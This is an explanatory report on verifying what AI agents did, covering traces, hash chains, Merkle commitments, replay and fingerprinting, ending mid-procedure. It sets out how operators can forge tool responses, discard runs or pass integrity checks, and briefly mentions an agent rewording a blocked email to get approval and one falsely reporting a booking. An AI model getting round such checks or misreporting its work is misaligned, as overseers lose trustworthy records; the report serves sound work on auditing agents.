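# Verifying AI agent behaviour by self-contained replay or by interactive challenge

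## Agent runs, records and the claims a verifier can check

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model reads a task and proposes an action, such as a search, a database query or an email. A program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agents now act on accounts, files and money that belong to other people, and eventually someone disputes what an agent did. That person usually did not see the run, and most of the evidence comes from the party that ran the agent.

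Verifying an AI agent's behaviour means checking the account given by its operator, the party that ran it, without having to trust that party. An outsider can take a complete record of what happened and re-check it alone, or can ask the operator questions it could not have prepared for. Both ideas are older than AI agents and come from auditing, computer security and the part of cryptography that studies proofs.

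The *prover* ran the agent and makes a claim about what happened. The *verifier* checks that claim without trusting the prover. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the prover can do almost anything short of breaking standard cryptography. It may swap the model, alter inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and show only the results that suit it. In support, the paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Many provers rent the model from a provider and run only the surrounding program. The verifier must then also assume that the provider is honest, as the paper states openly.

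A third party that took no part in the check, such as a customer, a regulator or a court, often becomes involved later. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, and that Article 12 does not say which records settle which claim. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a harder situation in which one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, harm follows, and a neutral party has to judge the record without trusting either operator.

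### What happens in a run

An *agent run* is one task that an agent carries out, from the first instruction to the last action. It consists of *steps*, each with one model call. In each step, the surrounding program, called the *harness*, sends the model a context containing the instructions, the task and what has happened so far. The model returns text and usually a tool request with arguments. The harness executes the request and appends the tool's response to the context.

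The *trace* is the ordered record of these steps. Grigor and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = \big((y^{(0)},T^{(0)}),\,(y^{(1)},T^{(1)}),\,\dots,\,(y^{(n)},T^{(n)})\big)$$

where $y^{(j)}$ is the model's text at step $j$ and $T^{(j)}$ lists each tool call of that step as a tool, an input and a result. The formula has no separate place for the context, since in their model the context simply accumulates. Real harnesses sometimes shorten it as it grows, so a usable trace stores the context that the model actually received. In work on single model calls, "trace" means something smaller: the record of the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to its output.

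The contents of a trace depend on its purpose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and every other interaction as part of the trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources and environment the action drew on, which code versions were loaded, and which other agent asked for it. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between model versions, raises privacy problems and may be something a provider's contract forbids logging. A verifier can use such a record to settle whether a person approved a payment, but it is much less useful for running the same model call again.

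Normally, only the harness writes the trace. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three kept an append-only log written by the software itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. Language models read the code and cited a file and line for every verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that passed, but the human spot-check did not sample this property.

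### Fixing a record in place

The rest of this report uses a few cryptographic tools. A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256. Any change to the data changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

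In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Editing entry 50 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 51. But whoever controls the whole log can edit entry 50 and recompute every later hash, so, as Zhao notes, a chain that verifies may still have been rewritten unless an independent party holds a checkpoint. A signature doesn't help either if the person rewriting the log also holds the key. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) therefore want the key to stay with a service that has no stake in the outcome.

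A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. After the prover hands it over, any data the prover later reveals must hash to the same value. If the data are easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the prover adds a random number before hashing. Checking a single entry against a plain hash of a whole trace requires all the other entries.

A *Merkle tree* lets the prover commit to a whole run and reveal individual steps later. The prover hashes every step, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single *root* remains. To *open* a step, the prover reveals it with a proof that it belongs to the commitment. In a Merkle tree, that proof is the path of neighbouring hashes from the step up to the root. For a run of 200 steps, the path holds eight hashes, or 256 bytes, and the verifier sees only hashes of the other 199 steps. Bindschaedler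 and colleagues publish these 32-byte roots on a public blockchain, where neither side in a dispute can revise them. A *committed trace* is one that the prover has fixed with a commitment before the verifier chooses which parts to check.

### Four claims

Someone who says "we can prove what our agent did" may mean any of four things:

1. Integrity: nobody has altered the record since the prover fixed it.
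2. Origin: the declared model and the declared tools produced what the record contains.
3. Compliance: the actions in the record obeyed a stated policy.
4. Effect: the effects that the record reports happened in the world.

Integrity is the easiest of these to show, but it doesn't establish origin. Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding harness, to write false entries in its log as it worked and seal the log with a hash chain. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes the same failure with signatures. A compromised agent with a valid certificate can run a different model, sign the output, and pass every cryptographic check, because a signature shows who issued a statement but not how they computed it.

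Even an integrity check covers only the data that is hashed. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) specifies a bundle with a hash-chained log, an optional signature and a script that checks them offline. It is an individual's draft at the internet standards body IETF, not a standard. The hash of each row covers seven fields, including the tool's name and the time, but deliberately omits the tool's inputs and outputs so that operators can redact and shorten them. An operator could therefore change the recipient of an email in such a log, and the script would still report success. Stone also acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging can fabricate a valid chain from the start.

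Zhao constructs a teaching case that can illustrate origin without compliance. A firm's policy requires a grant from its authorisation server for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a person must approve it before sending. The agent emails a document to a press address. Its own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail gateway logged the delivery with a matching attachment hash. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant. If a verifier had also established that the declared model proposed this email and the declared mail tool sent it, the record would be intact and its origin genuine, but the agent would still have broken the policy.

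Compliance can also be undecidable. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues show that a single field missing from the record can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the text, tries again and gets human approval. If the log omits the blocked attempt, nobody can tell a clean run from one that got around the rule. Zhao therefore wants a claim to specify, before anyone looks at the evidence, its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding.

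An agent can follow every rule about its actions and still fail to achieve the intended effect. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, when the flight is booked only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent could stay within budget, ask for approval and call the right tool, and the tool could still return a success message for a booking that the database never stored.

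None of the four claims covers what the record leaves out. In another version of Zhao's email case, a signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. Zhao argues more generally that two histories can leave identical logs, even if every email had a grant in one and the operator left an email without a grant out of the log in the other. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". One authenticated violation, checked against a complete list of grants, is enough to refute the claim that all emails complied, but supporting it requires a record from another writer that would have shown any violation.

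Agent records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved records omitted tool calls the model had made. The researchers noticed because they kept a second ledger outside the harness. When they compared records with that ledger, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

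*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) divides auditability into six properties instead of four, though it studies small control policies, not language-model agents. A measurement in the paper shows why the division matters. Rules extracted from independently trained policies overlapped substantially, yet in new situations the policies chose the same action about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Liu also notes that re-executing a recorded sequence verifies the record but cannot establish that the recorder was honest.

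### How good a check is

*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim passes the check. *Soundness error* is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. Auditors also use "completeness" to mean that every event reached the record, but "coverage" is a less ambiguous word for that.

Any figure for soundness error belongs to a particular claim. Keita and Homan consider a record $R$ that an independent observer makes of a computation, and a different record $R^*$ that a dishonest author offers with a signature $\sigma^*$. They require that

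$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{Verify}(R^*,\sigma^*)=1 \ \text{and}\ R^*\neq R\,]\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sig}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{hash}}$$

where the terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with one hash. Both are practically zero. The bound concerns integrity alone, though. If a doctored operating system feeds the observer false readings, $R$ itself is false and the inequality still holds.

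Evidence is *self-contained* if anyone can check it using only the evidence and public information, with no further answer from the prover. It is *transferable* if it can convince a third party who took no part in the check. Evidence with one property usually has the other, but not always. Stone's bundle is self-contained because any recipient can run the script offline. However, only the signer vouches for the public key inside, so a judge can confirm that some key signed the log but not whose key it was. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the published root can convince anyone, but the contents may stay encrypted until the operator discloses a key for each event. If the operator refuses, the court has a sound commitment but cannot read the data it covers.

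*Proof size* is the number of bytes the verifier receives, and it is a poor guide to how much work the verifier must do. A Merkle root for a 200-step run takes 32 bytes. The supporting records in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design add 512 bytes per event, or about 100 kilobytes if each step is one event. Both are quick to download and hash. But a verifier that reruns the declared model to check whether it produced those 200 actions needs the contexts, the model itself and hardware large enough to hold it. Checking can also take longer for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, such as privacy. Zhou measured about 97 microseconds to check an ordinary agent certificate and 13.8 milliseconds to check one that hides part of its contents.

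### A run of 200 steps

An operator might run an agent on a task for 200 steps, then present a trace with 200 entries and claim that the declared model and tools produced every one. The claim may be false for one entry (0.5 per cent of the run) or for ten (5 per cent). In those steps the operator may, for example, have run a cheaper model, or rewritten the model's action by hand and logged the new version. Only the operator knows whether any entries are false and, if so, which ones.

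Checking the steps around a false entry reveals little about it. If the operator rewrote the action at step 120, the context of step 121 contains the rewritten action, and the model did respond to that context, so a verifier who checks step 121 finds nothing wrong. Zhou proves the corresponding result for chains of agents, where an agent that faithfully processes an unverified input still produces an unverified output. A single false step may also be the only one that matters, if it is the step that sent the attachment. The arithmetic is simpler if we assume that checking a false step always exposes it, that checking a true step never raises an alarm, and that the trace omits nothing. All three assumptions favour the verifier.

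In *self-contained replay*, the verifier receives the whole trace and access to the declared model and the settings under which it ran. *Replay* means re-executing recorded computation on recorded inputs and comparing the results with the record. The verifier gives the model the recorded context of step 1, compares the model's action with the recorded one, and moves on to step 2. Where the agent called a tool, the verifier supplies the recorded response instead of, for example, sending the email again. It accepts if all 200 comparisons succeed. The prover doesn't have to answer any questions during the replay, and a third party with the same files can repeat the procedure.

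In *interactive challenge*, the verifier asks the prover a question, called a *challenge*, that the prover could not predict when it fixed its claim. For example, the operator might first send the 32-byte root of its 200 entries. The verifier then picks some step numbers at random, perhaps 37 and 152, and the operator opens those two entries so that the verifier can check them against the root and examine their contents. The verifier may also send the running system a new input and test whether the reply fits the declared model. An exchange can continue for several rounds, with each question depending on earlier answers.

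## Self-contained replay and what it assumes

Checking a computer by replaying its log is older than language models. In *PeerReview* (2007), Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel had each machine in a network keep a tamper-evident log of the messages it sent and received. Other machines then fed the logged messages into a reference copy of the same software and compared the results. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to unmodified programs by running them inside a virtual machine that logged every unpredictable input. One test used it to detect cheating in a multiplayer shooting game. Both designs assumed that the software behaves identically when given identical inputs and that the auditor has a copy of it, but a verifier can't count on either with an AI agent.

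### A replay, step by step

Suppose a verifier receives the trace of a 200-step run with its hash chain, a signature and the recorded tool responses. It first checks that the record is intact. In Stone's procedure for the AIVS format, the verifier recomputes the hash chain row by row and stops at the first mismatch. The signature covers a single *chain hash*, which the signer computes from all the row hashes.

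The signature step has two weaknesses. A bundle can pass without any signature, and the listed steps don't confirm that a signature belongs to the log it comes with. They check the signature on the chain hash in the signature file, but none recomputes that hash from the rows and compares the two. A verifier who followed only these steps could accept a rewritten log with an old, genuine signature. A careful verifier therefore adds the comparison.

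A hash chain alone also leaves the final event in a log unprotected, because no later entry holds that event's hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final event. Adding Merkle trees over batches of events exposed every edit and deletion. When they forked the log into two histories, each valid on its own, they could detect the fork only by comparing the histories with Merkle roots already published on a blockchain.

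Next, the verifier restarts the harness without network access, using the original task and settings. Whenever the harness makes a call, replay software returns the recorded response. *Repair or Resample* (2026) describes this procedure for debugging systems of several cooperating agents. The software first checks that each call matches the record, and ends the replay if it doesn't. The reconstruction is reliable only if the program is deterministic given the recorded values, and if someone resets, isolates or restores any outside state it depends on. For example, a harness that reads a local file missing from the record could take a different branch at step 60 and never reach the original step 61.

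*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that records all of an agent's external traffic through a proxy and replays it without network access. It reached a fidelity of 1.0 in 250 replays over five workloads. The proxy also replays the responses of any model the agent called over the network, so for such an agent the score shows that the harness repeated its behaviour but gives no evidence about the model. The median step took 98.3 per cent less time, as expected when there is no wait for a model to respond.

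Missing responses stop this kind of replay. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) replayed ten scenarios using only recorded model responses and observed no live model calls. But only two of ten tool-using workloads finished, because the software substituted the model's responses but not the tools'. Shortened responses also cause problems. Stone's reference software cuts outputs at 2,000 characters, so a verifier with only the bundle can't rebuild the context of a step that followed a longer response.

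Finally, the verifier can run the declared model on the recorded contexts. This takes far more compute than checking hashes or playing back responses, but it is the only step that tests whether the declared model would have proposed these actions.

### What the verifier repeats, and which claim that supports

People use "replay" for very different checks. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of them. It describes a system that ties each claim in an agent's answer to the passage it cites and to the run that produced it. *Bundle replay* reloads the stored record and rechecks its hashes and links, which takes 1.31 milliseconds. *Execution rerun* performs the procedure again and takes 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long.

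Rechecking the stored record is a good way to test its integrity. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 attempts to transplant claims, evidence or runs into records where they did not belong, and the full set of checks caught 1,275. When a citation was stored next to an independent trace with no link between them, only 18 per cent of transplanted claims were caught. But the researchers assume that the software that ran and recorded the agent can be trusted. Their simple word-matching test also accepted all 16 claims that they had worded to resemble a cited passage that didn't support them, so they report integrity and support separately.

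A verifier can also repeat policy decisions. In *Faramesh* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, replay checks the recorded proposals against the policy again, possibly under new rules, without rerunning the model or carrying out any action. If the verdicts match, the rules did allow the recorded actions given the recorded state, which is evidence of compliance. A match does not identify the model that made the proposals.

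He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, report a perfect result for executed actions. In their design the model only proposes an intent, and a separate control program checks the intent against policy before anything runs. For each step $t$ the program stores

$$C_t=\langle i_t,\;J_t,\;E_t,\;a_t,\;H(c_t),\;H(C_{t-1})\rangle$$

where $i_t$ is the intent, $J_t$ the model's justification, $E_t$ the verdict and $a_t$ the executed action. The last two fields are hashes of the context used for the verdict and of the previous entry. A script then went through these entries and reconstructed the executed action for all 7,500 permitted operations, which ran on simulated cloud infrastructure.

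The match shows that the entries were linked correctly and that the script found an action in each that agreed with the one executed. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could repeat the decisions, because each entry already contains the executed action and a script could get the right answer by reading it. Rerunning the policy would require the context $c_t$. He and Yu write that the chain preserves the context, but their formula stores only its hash, from which the context can't be recovered, so the full context must be stored elsewhere. Translating the model's placeholder names back into real machines also requires a mapping that the control program keeps in memory. The 7,500 entries exclude the 2,500 unsafe proposals that the system blocked, and an auditor may care most about refused actions. The test also didn't include an operator who writes false entries.

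Liu's check re-executes recorded actions in simulated control tasks from the recorded starting seeds and requires them to produce the same transitions. Live systems can't be restarted from a seed, so to check an agent that works on them, the verifier needs a snapshot, such as a copy of a customer database from just before the run. The verifier can then repeat the recorded tool calls on the copy. Matching responses are evidence that the recorded results came from the tools, and matching changes are evidence for the reported effects, though only inside the copy.

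| What the verifier repeats | What it takes from the record | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature checks | The whole run | Integrity |
| Policy decisions | Proposed actions and the state the policy used | Compliance of the recorded actions |
| The harness | Model and tool responses | Origin, for the harness's own part |
| Tools, in a restored environment | Tool calls and the starting state | Origin of tool responses, and effect inside the copy |
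| The model | Contexts and settings | Origin of the proposed actions |

### From a matching replay to "the agent did this"

Even if all 200 comparisons succeed, including those with the model's output, they don't by themselves show that the declared agent did what the trace reports and nothing else that matters. The verifier must also assume that the record is complete, that the recorded inputs are genuine, that the computation is reproducible, and that its own model and tools are the right ones.

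Records are often incomplete even without fraud. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But its average completeness was only 0.652 when measured against all the kinds of evidence that each scenario had declared, because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. It also drops or summarises events when its local buffer is full, so that the agent never has to wait for the recorder.

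Rhodes and Kang (2026) take the opposite approach in *Proof of Execution*. Only one component, the *effector*, has credentials to change anything, and it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before each lasting change. They use this to prove that every change within a declared boundary has an entry in the trace. The proof assumes that no other credential can make such changes and that nobody has compromised the recorder's key. If one operator controls the effector, the recorder and the accounts, an outsider must trust the operator that these conditions hold.

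Rhodes and Kang are unusually explicit about how much rests on running the system properly. Their adversary wins if a record passes the validator although one of the guarantees, such as authorisation or an unaltered history, does not hold. Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the probability of this is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tc}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{clock}}$$

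where the terms are the chances of an effect that nobody recorded, an input that nobody declared, and a faulty recorder clock. No cryptography makes these numbers small, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them. The bound also has no term for a dishonest recorder, because they assume that the recorder is trustworthy.

In their tests, the validator rejected every altered trace and every attempt to bypass authorisation, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. They say this confirms that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. A typical eight-event trace takes 1.1 kilobytes after compression, but that excludes the recorded tool responses and documents that a replay needs, which can add ten to a hundred times as much. They leave measuring how faithfully a stored run replays for later work.

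Hashing protects inputs only once they are recorded. A price series that was false when it arrived still gets a valid hash.

Replay has to reproduce the original output, or an honest operator will fail the check. Differences in hardware and in how a server groups requests can change a model's output even under identical settings. A match also has to be evidence of which model ran. If a cheaper model would have proposed the same tool call at step 57, a match on that call doesn't distinguish the two models. Comparing everything the model wrote at that step is a stricter test than comparing only the action.

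The last premise fails when the operator rents a model whose weights no outsider can download. The verifier could send the recorded contexts to the provider, but the check would then no longer be self-contained, because it would depend on the provider's honesty and on whether the provider still offers that version of the model.

### Two operators who pass

An operator wants its purchasing agent to choose a supplier that the operator secretly owns. Without changing the model, the operator writes three false quotes in which its supplier is the cheapest and logs them as responses from the quotation tool. The declared model compares the quotes and recommends the operator's supplier.

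Every hash in this trace matches, the policy allows the purchase, and the verifier gets the same results when it reruns the harness and the model. The declared model did make the recommendation. Replaying all 200 steps does not expose the fraud, because the trace is false only about where the quotes came from. For the claim that the declared tool produced the quotes, this replay has a soundness error of 1, the worst possible value. Rerunning the quotation tool on a snapshot would expose the fraud, but only if the snapshot came from someone other than the operator.

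The operator can also take an action by hand, search for a context in which the model would propose that action, and write the trace as if the context had come first. Grigor and colleagues exclude this by defining an authentic output as one that comes from an actual run of the agent, and they cite research on steering language models towards arbitrary outputs. Replay can't distinguish such a trace from an honest one, because it tests what the model does with a context at the time of replay, and the operator supplies the timestamps in a log like Stone's.

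Another operator records every run truthfully but chooses which one to show. Suppose its agent breaks a spending rule in 80 per cent of runs on some task. The operator runs it ten times on a test system and presents a clean trace. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them is clean is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

The trace correctly passes checks of integrity, origin and compliance, but it would be misleading to treat the run as typical. Grigor and colleagues don't solve this problem, because their proofs authenticate the outputs that reach the verifier but can't force the operator to deliver the rest.

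Discarding runs works best when the runs leave no records elsewhere, as in safety tests or investment advice. If the agent emailed outsiders during each discarded run, the mail gateway would still have records of those emails.

### Inputs that someone else vouches for

The purchasing fraud gets harder if suppliers sign their quotes. The operator can't forge a supplier's signature, and the verifier can check each quote against that supplier's public key. The machines in PeerReview signed their messages to each other for the same reason. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recent Notarized Agents applies this idea to AI agents. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it to the agent's owner, and publishes it in a log that independent witnesses co-sign. The owner can then reconstruct the agent's calls to those services without trusting the agent or its operator. The receipts also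 help with completeness, because the operator can't leave out a call undetected if the service has published a receipt for it.

Signing works only where services agree to do it, and it doesn't help with tools on the operator's own machine, such as a file search. The signature also has to cover the request and the time, or the operator could reuse a genuine quote from last month. Even then, the supplier that the operator secretly owns can sign any price.

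Most web services don't sign their responses in a way that lets a customer prove to others what the service sent. They use TLS, the encryption protocol behind https, but a record of a TLS session is proof only to the client. The client and server share the keys that protect the session, so the client could have forged the server's responses. VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, addresses this problem with *notarised* web sessions.

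A notary joins the client's side of the connection. The client and notary carry out the cryptography together, so neither can complete the session alone, but only the client sees the plain text. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. The operator, as client, can later reveal parts of the transcript and hide others, such as its access key. The verifier checks the revealed parts against the notary's signature. The web service doesn't have to change anything. These sessions typically have less than three times the overhead of direct calls.

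In VET, the operator needs a proof for every part of the agent, and the verifier checks that the parts fit together. For example, the quote in the model's context must match the quote in the notarised session with the supplier's website. That would stop the purchasing fraud as long as the quotes come from websites the operator doesn't control. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined scheme is sound only against adversaries that every component proof withstands. If any tool lacks an adequate proof, the operator can invent that tool's responses.

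Notarisation also brings in new parties to trust. A notary that colludes with the operator can sign a session that never took place, although splitting the role among several independent notaries makes this harder. The verifier must still trust the model provider, because a notarised session shows only that the provider's server returned a certain text. Notarisation also does not stop the operator from querying a price feed ten times and showing only the session that suits it.

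### Runs numbered in advance

To detect discarded runs, a verifier needs evidence recorded before anyone knows the outcome. Before the first model call, the operator could give each run the next number in a sequence, commit to the task, model version and settings, and publish the commitment somewhere it can't later edit. When the run ends, the operator would commit to the complete trace under the same number, so a verifier who sees trace 42 can ask for trace 41.

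Bindschaedler and colleagues supply most of the machinery. Their system groups events into batches called epochs, builds a Merkle tree with root $M_t$ over epoch $t$, and publishes

$$R_t=H(M_t\,\|\,R_{t-1})$$

on a blockchain, where $\|$ means joining the two values. Each published value depends on the one before, so a missing epoch breaks the sequence. If two published values claim the same epoch number under one identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. For 100,000 events in epochs of 100, they project a cost of 2.30 dollars on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, compared with 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself.

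Their system doesn't number runs, however. It publishes a value when an epoch closes, so an event omitted within an epoch leaves no visible gap. For discarded runs to be detectable, the operator would have to log the start of each run as a separate event and wait for its publication before calling the model. Someone also has to check that values are published on time, because an operator can delay publishing while it decides what to include.

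An operator can get around numbering by rehearsing a run in private and registering it only once it knows the result. The more exactly the computation repeats, the more reliably the rehearsal predicts the registered run. To prevent this, some input that affects the result must reach the operator only after the number is public, such as a customer's signed request or a supplier's signed quote. An operator could also keep a second agent outside the sequence. The model provider's count of calls might reveal that agent, if the provider is willing to share the count.

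Some run numbers will have no trace. The operator may say, sometimes truthfully, that those runs crashed. The verifier can't tell a crashed run from one the operator discarded, but it can set a rule in advance, such as counting every missing trace as a violation when it calculates how often the agent obeys its policy.

A trace can also disappear long after an honest run. The blockchain holds only the 32-byte root, so if the operator's storage fails and nobody has another copy, the root still proves that a log existed, but the contents are lost. Someone may also delete a trace deliberately and legitimately, for instance by destroying an encryption key to erase personal data. Even a partial loss matters, because a replay can't get past the first missing tool response. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want a separate agreement on who stores the contents and who may see them. An operator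 could deposit encrypted copies and their keys with an outside custodian, who would have to stay in business and keep the data confidential for as long as a dispute might arise. Without such a custodian, the verifier has to decide whether a missing trace counts as a failed check. Counting it as one means that an honest operator whose disk broke loses the dispute, while excusing it lets a dishonest operator delete the evidence.

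## Replay when a model does not repeat itself exactly

A verifier who runs the declared model on the recorded context of step 57 may get a different action even if the operator was honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software and settings stayed the same and random sampling was switched off. A verifier who accepts similar answers can avoid failing honest operators, but will also pass some dishonest ones.

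### Why the same prompt gives different tokens

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software then picks a token. At *temperature* zero, the software picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, it adds random noise to the logits, so other tokens also have a chance. The software generates this noise from a starting number, called a *seed*, so two machines with the same seed can add the same noise. Since picking the token is repeatable, differences between runs come from the logits.

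Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.1 gives 0.1, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.1) gives 0 because −999.9 rounds to −1000. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs that share the model, and how many requests the server is handling at once. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and other customers' requests can affect which part. Agent traces rarely record any of this, and an operator who rents the model usually has no way to find out.

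These rounding errors are tiny and change the output only when two tokens almost tie. Suppose "approve" has a logit of 12.31 and "refer" has 12.30. An error of 0.02 can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on the changed one. In an agent, the change can lead to a different tool call, for which the trace holds no response. Restarting each step from its recorded context keeps the change from affecting later steps, but it can still affect the rest of its own step. If two machines agree on 98 per cent of tokens, and disagreements are independent, they will write the same 300-token answer only about 0.2 per cent of the time ($0.98^{300}$).

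### Exact arithmetic or a tolerance

One remedy is to make the arithmetic identical on every run. Thinking Machines Lab did this with GPU routines whose results don't depend on what else the server is processing. A verifier with the same model, software and device can then rerun the model once and require an exact match, bit for bit. Zhou reports that EigenAI achieved bit-exact results on fixed GPU types with negligible loss of performance. Verde, a protocol for settling disputes about computations, uses reproducible operators for the same purpose. ReplayAudit, which checks samples of a committed trace, also relies on bit-exact replay.

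If the replay must match the original exactly, a dishonest operator cannot alter even one token without failing the check. A substituted model passes only where it writes exactly what the declared model would have written, in which case the action is also the same. But exact replay requires the operator to have used deterministic routines during the original run, and the verifier needs a matching machine. If a dispute reaches court three years later, someone has to find the same type of GPU and the same software version.

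The other remedy is to measure how much results vary between honestly run machines and accept any difference within that range. This works across different hardware, but a dishonest operator can make any change that keeps the results within the range without being caught. The verifier also has to decide which setups count as honest, and including more varied ones widens the range. Karvonen and colleagues faced this choice with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Running it correctly with HuggingFace, a common software library, changed the results about as much as deliberately storing some of the model's intermediate values at reduced precision. They left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest group because including them would have made the reduced precision look normal. A verifier with the same rule could wrongly suspect an honest operator who used that library.

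### Checking recorded tokens in one pass

Checking a recorded output takes less work than generating it, because the verifier already has the tokens. To generate 300 tokens, a model runs 300 times in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. To check them, the verifier feeds the context and all 300 recorded tokens into its copy of the model together. The model computes the logits for every position in parallel, using only the tokens before each one. The verifier then compares each recorded token with the one its copy would have chosen. A disagreement at token 40 doesn't spread to token 41, because the verifier supplies the recorded token 40 even if its copy would have chosen a different one.

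Karvonen and colleagues put the speed of this parallel mode, called *prefill*, at three to five times that of generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim much more in *VeriLLM*, a design for networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs. They say that checking costs about 1 per cent of the original computation, and they give the ratio as

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{verify}}}{C_{\mathrm{infer}}}=\frac{T_{\mathrm{prompt}}}{T_{\mathrm{prompt}}+T_{\mathrm{output}}}$$

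where $T$ is a length in tokens. By this formula, the cost falls to 1 per cent only if the output is 99 times as long as the prompt. Agent steps tend to be the opposite, with a long context and a short action. For a context of 20,000 tokens and an action of 200, the same formula gives 99 per cent. The formula is crude, but it's right that checking saves little in such a step, since most of the work is reading the context and the verifier has to read it too.

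A verifier can also save work by checking all 200 of an agent's steps in one pass over the final transcript. This works only if the harness never shortened or rewrote the context, because the final transcript then contains every earlier context.

VeriLLM's verifiers need the complete output, the model, and thresholds calibrated on real hardware. A randomly chosen committee of verifiers gives the verdict, and a dispute can go to a new committee once. Wang and colleagues assume that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, so an outsider who relies on the recorded verdict is also relying on that majority.

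### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. While generating text, the provider records a fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer before the logits. The method uses large values because rounding affects them less than small ones. The provider fits a polynomial through these values and their positions and stores only its coefficients, which take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens instead of 262 kilobytes. The verifier recomputes the values in one pass and accepts if the differences stay below set thresholds.

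In tests with three models and thousands of generations, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. They report that validation runs at up to 100 times the speed of the original generation. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation.

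They also point out a bigger problem for anyone checking an agent, which is that a provider can write any text it likes, run the correct model over it, and record perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the model processed the text but not that it chose the words, so an operator who replaced the action at step 120 by hand would still pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, has the same gap, although it needs 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC and detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. They argue that fingerprints still remove the main economic motive for cheating, because a provider that uses a cheaper model must also run the correct one to produce the fingerprints. This is a good argument about providers that want to save money, but it doesn't help against an operator who wants to hide what its agent did and is willing to pay for a second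 computation.

### Token-DiFR

To check the choice of words, Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which uses the random seed. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier fix a specification, including the weights, numerical precision, temperature, seed and any filter that excludes unlikely tokens.
2. The provider generates the answer as usual and logs the tokens.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the context and the logged tokens in one pass, which gives the logits $\ell$ at each position.
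4. It recreates the noise $g$ from the seed and finds the token $\hat t$ with the highest value of $\ell+T\,g$, where $T$ is the temperature. Its own copy would have chosen this token.
5. It scores the logged token $t^*$ by how far it falls short:

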